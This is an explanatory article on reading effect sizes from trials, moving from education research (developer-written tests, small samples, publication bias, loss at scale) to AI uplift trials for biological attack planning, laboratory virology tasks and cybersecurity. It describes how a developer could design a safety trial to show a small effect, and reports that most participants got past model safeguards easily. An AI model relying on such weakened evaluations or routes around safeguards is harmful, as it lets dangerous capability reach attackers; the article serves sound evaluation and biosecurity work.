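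Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A company can call a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished, while an independent researcher usually has to report to the funder. The Hechinger Report also describes developers who wrote their own tests or dropped students from the treatment group after random assignment. In one reading study, the researchers excluded struggling students who didn't finish the programme but kept similar students in the control group.

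An AI company would like a trial of its tutoring product to show a large effect, but it may prefer a small one when the trial tests whether AI helps people make a pathogen. The education evidence comes only from developers who wanted large effects, so the figure of 1.7 doesn't carry over to safety trials. But a company could use much the same methods to get the result it wants in either kind of trial. To get a small effect, it could give participants too little time or training, or choose a task on which AI is unlikely to help.

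Early studies in education often compared schools that had chosen to use a programme with similar schools that had not. The schools that volunteered may have had better teachers or principals, which is hard to adjust for. Slavin and Cheung (2017) report that such comparisons give effects more than 1.4 times as large as those from randomized experiments. Evans and Yuan, however, found similar effects with and without randomization in low- and middle-income countries.

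### Participants, timing and control groups

How the remaining sources inflate effects is clear, but researchers have measured them less well. Developers often try a new programme first on the people they expect to benefit most, and schools are more likely to join a trial if they expect to gain from it. For example, programmes that teach students to see ability as something they can improve consistently work better for low achievers. An effect measured in such participants may be real, but it will be smaller in a broader population.

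Hand-picked participants are also often alike, so their scores vary less, which inflates the effect size. For individual tutoring during the school day, the inflation is about a fifth. Dividing by the spread of school averages or of students' gains, rather than of individual students' scores, inflates effect sizes more, by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.

Measuring outcomes early also contributed to the larger effects. Winning a lottery place at one of Boston's high-performing charter schools had large effects on test scores at the time, more moderate effects on going to college and limited effects on finishing it. These outcomes differ in kind as well as timing, so fading may not explain the whole decline.

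Finally, a weak control condition makes effects larger. The Perry Preschool Project, an early American trial, compared children in preschool with children cared for almost entirely at home. In the later Head Start Impact Study, most of the control children attended some other centre, which is one reason its effects were smaller. The two results can both be right, because Perry estimates what preschool adds where children would otherwise stay at home, and Head Start estimates what one more programme adds where many already exist. A trial that compares AI with no help at all resembles Perry, while one that compares it with the internet is closer to Head Start.

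### Why the discounts don't simply multiply

Multiplying all these ratios together would probably shrink effects far too much, because it counts some of the same inflation several times. Leaving a failed trial unpublished, for instance, contributes to the developer effect, to publication bias and to the large effects in small trials. The product of 2 for the researchers' own test, 2 for a small sample, 2 for publication, 1.7 for the developer and 1.4 for the lack of randomization is 19, which would reduce an effect of 0.40 SD to 0.02 SD.

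These factors overlap only partly. Cheung and Slavin found that every factor they studied still mattered after they controlled for the others. In the trials that Gilbert and Soland analysed, however, each doubling of the sample was associated with an effect 0.05 SD smaller, and that difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD once they allowed for variation between test questions.

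Multiplying the ratios for separate study problems sometimes gives a good estimate of their combined effect. In HuffPost's *What Is a Large Effect Size?*, Slavin reports average effects from 611 studies that did not use the researchers' own tests. The average was 0.32 SD in small studies without random assignment and 0.11 SD in large randomized ones, a ratio of 2.9. Multiplying the separate ratios for sample size and randomization gives 2.8. These two problems seem to overlap little, but this result doesn't justify assuming the same about other problems.

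Researcher-made tests might also inflate effects by a fixed amount instead of multiplying them. Gilbert and Soland's averages fit either an added 0.14 SD or a multiplication by 2.4, so they can't show which is right. For a trial that reports 0.60 SD, subtracting 0.14 SD gives 0.46 SD, while dividing by 2.4 gives 0.25 SD.

Like Kraft, Slavin suggests comparing a study with others of the same type, which avoids most of these adjustments. An effect of 0.20 SD is well above average for a large randomized trial but well below average for a small study without randomization. This seems the best approach when enough similar studies exist, but most AI trials don't have them yet, so evaluators have to rely on rough downward adjustments.

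### A checklist for any trial

Each adjustment below applies to a favourable result from a trial with the corresponding problem. The adjustments come from education, so for AI trials their sizes are less certain than their directions.

| Question | If yes | Reason to adjust less, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers write the test or match it to the treatment? | Divide by 2 to 4 to predict a broad outcome | The narrow task is itself the concern |
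| Were there fewer than about 250 participants? | Divide by up to 2 | The team committed to publishing any result |
| Could a disappointing result have gone unpublished? | Cut by a quarter, or by up to a half if most results are missing | The trial belongs to a programme that publishes everything |
| Did the evaluator want a large effect? | Divide by about 1.7 | An outside team controlled the data and analysis |
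| Did participants or schools choose their own group? | Divide by about 1.4 | The groups had similar scores and motivation beforehand |
| Did the researchers pick people likely to benefit? | Lower it for the general population; no reliable figure | The people of concern resemble the participants |
| Were the participants unusually alike? | Recalculate with the SD of a broader population | The raw effect answers the question |
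| Is the SD that of gains or group averages? | Divide by 1.5 to 3, or recalculate | The comparison studies used the same SD |
| Did the researchers measure the outcome immediately? | Lower it for lasting effects; no reliable figure | The harm or benefit is immediate |
| Did the control group have less help than people normally have? | Lower it; no reliable figure | Real users would also have no other help |
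| Was the outcome measure noisy? | Raise it, by about 10% for a typical standardized test | The researchers already corrected for measurement error |

Suppose an AI company tests its own tutoring product on 80 volunteers, using a quiz it wrote and gave straight after the lesson, and reports an effect of 0.80 SD. Dividing by 2 to 4 to correct for the quiz leaves 0.20 to 0.40 SD on a broader exam. Dividing by 3 for the quiz, 2 for the small sample and 1.7 for the developer's involvement leaves 0.08 SD, but this probably counts some of the inflation twice. An evaluator might reasonably expect an effect between 0.08 and 0.40 SD. The upper part of that range is more plausible if the company preregistered the trial and had committed to publishing any result, because much of the discount for small samples and developer involvement corrects for results that go unreported.

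## How much of an effect is lost at scale?

Correcting a trial's result for its test, sample and sponsor gives a rough estimate of the programme's effect on the people who took part, but the effect may be smaller for the next ten thousand people. The economist John List calls this loss at scale a "voltage drop". In VoxDev's *Ideas getting bigger and better*, he argues that researchers should identify the likely causes of a drop before policymakers commit to expanding a programme.

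Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, trace smaller effects at scale to statistical inference, the population and the situation. Statistical inference concerns when evidence is strong enough to act on. If an early result was a fluke, the programme had no real effect to lose. The population can change, and people who join later may benefit less than the first participants. The situation includes the staff, the organization in charge and the help people already have. Strictly speaking, only changes in population and situation cause loss at scale, but comparisons of early and late results usually mix their effects with early errors.

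### Early errors and real losses

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented to people, such as a reminder letter, that involves no ban or significant financial incentive. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science inside government. The government trials covered 23 million people, and the units kept a record of every trial they ran. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

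DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Removing that share of the 7.3-point difference lowers the journal average to about 3.6 points. Government nudges were therefore about 60% weaker than academic ones, compared with 84% in the raw figures. Most of the remaining difference comes from the types of nudge used. Academic researchers more often dealt with people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

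The 70% figure depends on a statistical model. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap. The median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government ones, so the journal trials could reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the government results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true average, but the median among people who ran nudges for a living was 1.95.

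The Investing in Innovation fund, a US government programme, tested whether successful educational programmes still work when expanded. It awarded $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2016 and required independent evaluations. The Institute of Education Sciences, the US Department of Education's research arm, reported that 12 of the first 67 evaluations found a positive impact on an academic outcome. However, 48 of the 67 were of new ideas with little evidence behind them, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dirty secret about educational innovation* (2018), so this is not the success rate of proven programmes. The final review, *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024), covers 148 evaluations.

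| Type of grant | Positive among the first 67 | Positive among all 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Development: new ideas | 4 of 48 (8%) | 15 of 99 (15%) |
| Validation: some earlier evidence | 6 of 15 (40%) | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Scale-up: strongest earlier evidence | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| All | 12 of 67 (18%) | 39 of 148 (26%) |

*In the final review, "positive" means at least one statistically significant benefit for students and no significant harm.*

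Programmes with earlier evidence succeeded about three times as often as new ideas, but half of the programmes with earlier evidence still showed no clear benefit. That half may include programmes that never worked, programmes that lost their effect, and programmes whose real effect was too small for the evaluation to detect. The success rates don't show how many belong to each group. Poor delivery was probably not the main problem, because 101 of the 148 evaluations found that the grantee had delivered the programme adequately. At least 62 programmes therefore ran broadly as planned without a confirmed benefit, although some of their evaluations were too weak to count.

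Even the 56% for Scale-up grants may not describe programmes at full size. For about two thirds of those grantees, the evaluation left out a fairly large number of the schools, teachers or students they served, often without explanation.

### Scarce staff and different students

Tennessee's class-size experiment and California's later reform show what can happen when a programme needs more skilled people than are available. Krueger (1999) analysed data on 11,600 Tennessee students whom the experimenters had randomly assigned to classes of different sizes between kindergarten and third grade. Scores rose by four percentile points in a student's first year in a small class, and the advantage grew by about one point a year after that. In kindergarten, having about seven fewer students per class raised scores by about 0.20 SD.

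In 1996, California began cutting classes in the same grades from about 30 students to 20 statewide, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, a non-experimental study, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) compared changes in class size and test scores between grades and years within the same schools. They estimated that having ten fewer students per class raised school average scores by about 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.06 SD in reading, if teachers' experience and qualifications stayed the same.

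The reform created 25,000 teaching jobs in two years, and schools filled many of them with people who had no experience or lacked full certification. Having a first-year teacher lowered scores by 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, compared with having a teacher with at least two years' experience. A child who moved into a smaller class with a new teacher therefore had roughly no net gain. Some poor areas also lost experienced teachers to new jobs in richer areas. The damage was mostly temporary, because the share of inexperienced teachers fell almost to its old level within a few years.

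Tennessee's effect of 0.20 SD and California's of 0.10 SD are not directly comparable, because Jepsen and Rivkin divided California's effect by the standard deviation of school averages. If this inflated the effect by the usual factor of 1.5 to 3, California's effect in mathematics was only about 0.03 to 0.07 SD on Tennessee's scale. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the different grades and tests in the two studies rather than expansion. The harm from inexperienced teachers is clearer evidence of loss at scale, because the reform itself created the need to hire them.

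Tutoring programmes face similar shortages, and larger programmes have had smaller average effects. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. The average fell from 0.55 SD in programmes for fewer than 100 students to 0.32 SD for 100 to 399, 0.25 SD for 400 to 999 and 0.14 SD for 1,000 or more. Among American programmes evaluated with standardized tests, the average was 0.21 SD for 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for 1,000 or more. Only nine of the trials covered programmes in the largest group, although about three quarters of American public school students live in districts that would probably need one that large.

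Non-randomised evaluations of recent large programmes found even smaller effects. In Nashville, where tutoring reached more than 4,000 students, reading scores rose by 0.09 SD but mathematics scores did not. The UK's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English, and had no effect on older pupils.

These figures compare different programmes, so they do not show one programme losing three quarters of its effect as it grew. Kraft and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline:

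- **Selective reporting.** The average effect was 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed studies and 0.22 SD in others, but two statistical checks found little sign of bias.
- **Less tutoring.** Programmes for 1,000 or more students offered 27 hours on average, against 39 hours in programmes for 100 to 399. Adjusting for this and many other features of the programmes and studies removed about 30% of the decline.
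- **Different students.** Smaller programmes served more children who were still learning English, had special educational needs or came from poor families. Some earlier studies found that tutoring helps disadvantaged or low-achieving students more, so expansion may add students with less to gain.
- **Weaker delivery.** Few of the trials measured it. In several large districts after the pandemic, however, tutoring reached fewer students than planned, and for less time.

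Good design seems to limit the loss, at least at moderate scale. Kraft and colleagues looked separately at programmes that followed common recommendations, such as frequent sessions in person, during school hours, with no more than three students per tutor. Among these programmes, the average effect was 18% lower in those for 100 to 399 students than in the smallest ones, compared with 42% lower among all programmes. For 400 to 999 students the difference was smaller, with a decline of 44% in the programmes that followed the recommendations and 54% among all programmes.

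### A change of provider

A trial in Kenya gives stronger evidence on delivery because it randomised who ran the programme. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 192 government primary schools to three groups of 64. One group received an extra teacher through the charity World Vision, one received an extra teacher through the government, and one received none. The teachers had fixed-term contracts, which in principle gave them a reason to work hard because renewal depended on performance.

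Test scores rose by about 0.18 SD in the charity's schools, but the effect in the government's schools was indistinguishable from zero, even though the teachers had identical contracts. Differences in the teachers' observable characteristics explained little of the gap. Teachers in the government's schools waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays had smaller gains. The government also made fewer monitoring visits, but the number of visits had no clear link with the results.

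Politics probably mattered too. While the trial was running, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, nearly one per school. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, which it might never have done over a small pilot. Bold and colleagues found signs that the dispute weakened teachers' incentive to perform well in the government's schools, presumably because they came to expect permanent jobs regardless of their performance.

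The trial also tested different versions of the contract. Scores rose by about 0.4 SD where teachers received the higher salary and parents' committees were trained to supervise them, but few schools had this combination. The government did not adopt the more successful versions in its national programme, and no correction to the trial's estimate could have predicted the resulting loss of effect.

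### Side effects and control groups that catch up

Expansion can also affect people outside the programme, and not always harmfully. When California made its classes smaller, some families moved their children from private to public schools. *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms* finds that this shift raised public schools' test scores by more than the smaller classes did directly. A trial in a few schools would have missed most of this effect. However, part of the gain may just reflect the arrival of higher-scoring children.

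Control groups do better when the programme being tested, or a similar one, becomes common. By December 2022, 37% of American public schools reported offering intensive tutoring. A new tutoring trial in those schools would partly compare the programme with similar ones, as the Head Start study did, so it would probably find a smaller effect even if the tutors were as good as before.

### Which losses carry over to AI?

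Copies of a language model don't have to be recruited or trained, so a million users can have the same system that a hundred people used in a trial. The shortage that weakened California's reform therefore has no close counterpart. The nearest is a shortage of computing power, which may lead a company to give most users a smaller model or limit their use of the better one.

Copying an AI model exactly helps preserve an effect at scale only if people receive what the trial tested. Trial participants may get training, technical support or a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. The effect can also shrink if the product depends on people who deliver it poorly. A tutoring chatbot in schools needs teachers to set aside time for it, and some will do this less conscientiously than the teachers who volunteered for the trial.

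Low take-up is likely to cause larger losses. In a trial where 60% of participants use AI, offering it might raise the success rate by 6 percentage points. If only 15% of the public use it, and it helps each user just as much, the same offer would add 1.5 points, or three quarters less. The loss is greater still if ordinary users put in less effort than trial participants, who often have a schedule, a payment and a researcher waiting for their results. Ordinary users have none of these.

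An evaluator shouldn't make the same reduction when estimating uplift for an attacker, because millions of uninterested users would lower the average effect without making determined attackers less dangerous.

Competing influences are a particular problem for persuasion. A participant in a trial hears from one chatbot, while a voter also hears from friends, the news and the other side's campaign, which may have its own chatbot. Some of AI's benefits at work could shrink for the same reason. AI help with a job application gives one candidate an advantage, but much of that advantage disappears once every candidate has the same help.

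Control groups will probably catch up faster than in education, because people can start using a new AI system within minutes. As search engines and office programs add AI, an "internet only" control group represents fewer people's real alternative. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models people already have, while a government preparing for attacks needs to know the total effect of AI compared with no AI. The added effect can be close to zero while the total effect keeps growing, so a small difference between two successive models is weak evidence that the danger is low.

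The effect of AI can also grow after a trial, because companies frequently replace their models with more capable ones, whereas a school programme may stay the same or deteriorate as it expands. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones were available by the time it reported its results in 2026. Users may also become more skilled with practice. An estimate can therefore be accurate for the model tested but too low for the models people use a year later.

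For these reasons, applying the losses seen at scale in education to AI as a fixed discount would be a mistake. An evaluator of a consumer product can multiply the effect of using it by a realistic rate of take-up. List's advice to look for threats before expanding is also a reason to add a group that gets the ordinary public version, without training or reminders, so that the trial measures part of the loss directly. For dangerous tasks, it is more useful to add a group of skilled, motivated participants and to repeat the trial when a substantially better model appears.

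## How much has AI helped people with dangerous tasks?

The published trials have found anything from no measurable gain to success rates about three and a half times as high as without AI. The large gains come from computer tasks in which people submit answers or plans. In the largest laboratory trial, people with AI were no more likely to finish the whole task, although they got further. Most of the evidence concerns biology, and the laboratory trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

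### Written plans

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models that are several generations old. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people with varying expertise plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

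OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet plus a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 SD or more, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit for experts.

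Anthropic has since run its own planning trials and reported them in system cards, which AI companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, novices planned how to acquire biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, the help from AI was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic said that even the best plan from its early trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

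Later trials tested people with more training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that biologists with doctorate-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with AI as with the internet alone. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes trials with 33 such biologists. The AI group earned 64% of the available points and the internet group 37%, a statistically significant difference, but none of the participants' plans was fully workable.

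The lower ratio of 1.7 in the later trials doesn't mean that newer models help less, because the tasks differed and a control score of 37% meant the ratio could not have exceeded 2.7. It is also hard to tell from either result how much AI increases the danger. A plan's score adds up points for many details, but a single wrong detail can make the plan fail, so average scores can rise a lot before anyone produces a plan that works.

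### Questions on a screen

The 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues report is an odds ratio. They estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which makes a correct answer about 3.5 times as likely. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% with AI. The effect is about 0.79 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.06. Even the lower limit is above the 90th percentile of effects in the 747 education trials.

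Ten of the 57 participants had no science or engineering background. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47 had technical training and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI on coding and design problems, usually one problem each.

Six of the eight AI benchmarks in the study depend on the same ten people. Those people answered enough questions to show that AI helped them, but ten is too few to show much about how the benefit varies among novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than most novices would.

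The results below are average scores.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 23 pp |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31 pp |
| Coding problem with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61 pp |
| Six-part virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 pp |

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four AI benchmarks that had expert scores. On the virology questions, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. However, the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts also worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show that novices with AI are as capable as experts with AI.

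AI models working alone often scored higher than novices with AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. Many participants would have done better by copying a good model's answer, but they sometimes overruled correct advice or couldn't tell which of several models was right.

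The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This is weak evidence that novices add something to what a model can do, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on them early.

Given the gap between models and novices, a more practised user could probably do better on the same questions than the trial's participants did. Safeguards did little to hold the participants back, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

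AI gave no clear benefit on the six-part design problem, which took up to 13 hours. Participants had to work through the parts in order, and the AI group did better on one and worse on three. This was the task most like a real project, but it is a poor test of whether AI helps with long projects. Only about 15 people attempted it, and the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left a requirement out of the instructions for the last part.

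### Work in a laboratory

Few trials have measured whether people could do the physical work, and the early ones were small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience worked on a three-day task with a harmless product. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

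On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final test confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. The apparent gain was therefore threefold on the first attempt, but 1.3-fold after the second and 1.5-fold on the final test. Chance could explain even the first result. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups.

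The pilot was more useful for showing how AI can fail in a laboratory. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is much larger. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no other instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, and the scientists who judged the results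 didn't know which group a sample came from.

Active Site, the research non-profit that ran it, chose three of the five tasks as the core of the trial: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
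| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so no single result shows that AI helped or hindered people. Only nine people finished all three core tasks, fewer than forecasters had expected in either group, so the main result is very imprecise.

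To get a more precise answer, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows the effect to differ between tasks and skill to differ between participants. The model estimates a 1.42-fold effect (0.74 to 2.62) for a new task of the same general kind, with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks, it estimates a 1.32-fold effect (0.69 to 2.35). The upper limit of 2.62 also appears in the main result by coincidence.

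The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, although the researchers did not plan it in advance. It makes a fivefold gain for novices with mid-2025 models very unlikely, but a doubling is still plausible.

The evidence that AI helped people make progress is stronger. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more of the AI group succeeded than of the control group (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17). These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be. Anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had passed the first three, so an early lead carries over into the later counts. A second model avoids this problem because it uses only the furthest step each person reached. Its estimates of the probability that AI helped people get further range from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

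The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than the internet group, with an interval from one to eleven days. It typically needed three attempts to succeed, compared with four for the internet group.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from using AI more.

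### From one step to the whole job

A job with several steps succeeds only if every step does. Let p₁ be the chance of passing the first step, p₂ the chance of passing the second for people who have passed the first, and so on up to the last step, k. Then:

chance of finishing = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a task has k steps and AI multiplies the chance of passing each one by r, it multiplies the chance of finishing by rᵏ. Small gains at each step can therefore produce a large ratio between finishing rates with and without AI, but only if AI helps throughout. The table shows an invented job with five steps. Without AI, people have a 50% chance of passing each step, so 3.1% finish.

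| Effect of AI | Share who finish with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Raises every step to 60% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| Raises the first step to 90% and changes nothing else | 5.6% | 1.8 |
| Raises four steps to 60% but lowers one to 25% | 3.2% | 1.04 |

In the first case, a gain that looks modest at each step makes people 2.5 times as likely to finish. In the third case, AI helps with four of the five steps but barely changes the final result, because bad advice on the other step cancels those gains. If novices can't do one of the steps even with AI, none of them finish, however much AI helps with the rest.

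Even the first case would be hard to detect in a trial. With 76 people in each group, about six would finish with AI and two without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A large ratio can also describe a very small chance of success. Suppose a task had three steps, and AI raised the success rate at each from 5% to 17%, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The chance of finishing would rise 39-fold, from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200, but more than 99% of people who tried would still fail. How alarming this is depends largely on how many people try.

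Multiplying the overall success rates of separate tasks usually gives the wrong estimate of how many people will complete them all, because the rate for each later task should be the rate among people who passed the earlier ones. In the internet group of the laboratory trial, the rates for the three core tasks multiply to 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. One reason is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. Another is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so multiplying the two rates counts the difficulty of cell culture twice.

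In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group lost its lead at DNA assembly. Fourteen people in the AI group and nine in the internet group succeeded at virus production, but only four of the fourteen also succeeded at DNA assembly, compared with five of the nine. If the AI group had matched the internet group's rate at DNA assembly, about eight of its members would have finished instead of four, and the trial would have reported a 1.5-fold gain.

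These numbers are too small to show that AI made people worse at DNA assembly. The difference could be due to chance. AI may also have helped less able people through cell culture and virus production, who then failed at DNA assembly because it was less useful there. That would lower the success rate among people who reached DNA assembly without making anyone worse at it. Comparing only the people who reach a late step is no longer a randomized comparison, because AI affects who reaches it.

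To avoid this problem, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting the job into segments and having every participant attempt every segment, even after failing the one before. Each comparison then includes everyone who was randomly assigned. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since a trial can't show a benefit from AI on a task that everyone completes without it. But if AI doesn't help much, so few people finish a very hard task that the result is nearly uninformative, as happened in the larger trial. A task that perhaps a quarter of the control group can finish seems better.

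Time also matters, because people can often repeat a step that fails. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% after five attempts and 57% after eight. AI can speed up the early steps, which leaves more time for attempts at the later ones. Some of the progress people made with AI over eight weeks might therefore have become finished work over six months. But extra time helps much less if people repeat the same mistake because the model keeps giving them the same wrong advice.

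### Why the screen and laboratory results differ

Both trials used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model quality does not explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 in the screen-based trial, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

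How the trials were scored probably matters most. In the screen-based trial, participants submitted text or code, which a language model can produce directly. About 80% of those with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions, and their responses averaged 92 words, compared with 41 without AI. In education trials, this kind of measure is called a close outcome, like a test that matches the lessons. Participants in the laboratory had to produce a dish of living cells, which no model could do for them. They had to understand its advice, carry it out and notice when something had gone wrong.

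Laboratory tasks are also longer. Most of the screen-based questions were single steps that didn't affect the next question, so a wrong answer lost only one mark. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste days of work, and people may not realize that it was wrong. Even participants who said they were 100% confident in the screen-based trial scored only about 45% with AI and 35% without.

The most common explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. This would explain why participants found YouTube more helpful than any AI model, since a video can show a technique. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily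 but that it helps them less in the lab.

But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which relies on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The AI group did worse only on DNA assembly, much of which is planning done at a screen, and models often gave wrong answers during that planning. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

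Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion from the participants' conversations with the models. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for predicting how much newer models will help, because a better model can correct wrong advice even though it can't replace practice with equipment.

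### Newer models and more skilled people

Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI's laboratory advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with a 2026 model making correct recommendations where an earlier one had made wrong ones. If bad advice on DNA assembly held the AI group back, a repeat of the trial with a newer model could find a much larger effect on the whole job, even if AI helped no more with the other tasks. This is only a prediction, because correct advice in a transcript helps only if a novice understands and follows it.

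A new trial is affordable: the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). The author says finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Four people spent more than a year on the trial, and four leading models came out while it was running. The author proposes running such trials about every six months, with several models in each. Adding a model is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

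Each new trial would need its own internet-only group. The 6.6% success rate from 2025 is useful for planning, but comparing it directly with a later AI group would mix the effect of the models with the effects of different participants, equipment and teaching materials.

Trials with experts may be more urgent. The laboratory results above come from novices, who may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The planning studies suggest that trained people benefit at least as much, since the experts in OpenAI's study gained more than the students, though not significantly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, suggests that the gain depends on users' expertise, and that specialists in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A small gain for someone already close to succeeding could be more dangerous than a large gain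 for a beginner. But METR warns that trials with experts are harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no established way to score original research.

### Cybersecurity

*Helpful or Harmful? (2026)* tests how much AI helps people defend software. Participants find and repair security flaws in software taken from real projects. Each person works on two problems with AI and two without. They get 30 minutes per problem and can use the web throughout. The results are only weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers, who need to find just one flaw that the defenders have missed.

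The results from screen-based biology are probably a better guide to cyberattacks than the laboratory results, because cyberattacks are carried out through text and code. Trying again after a failure is also much faster. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, three attempts give a 49% chance of passing a step and ten give 89%. A program can make ten attempts in minutes, while participants in the laboratory trial needed days or weeks for a few attempts at cell culture.

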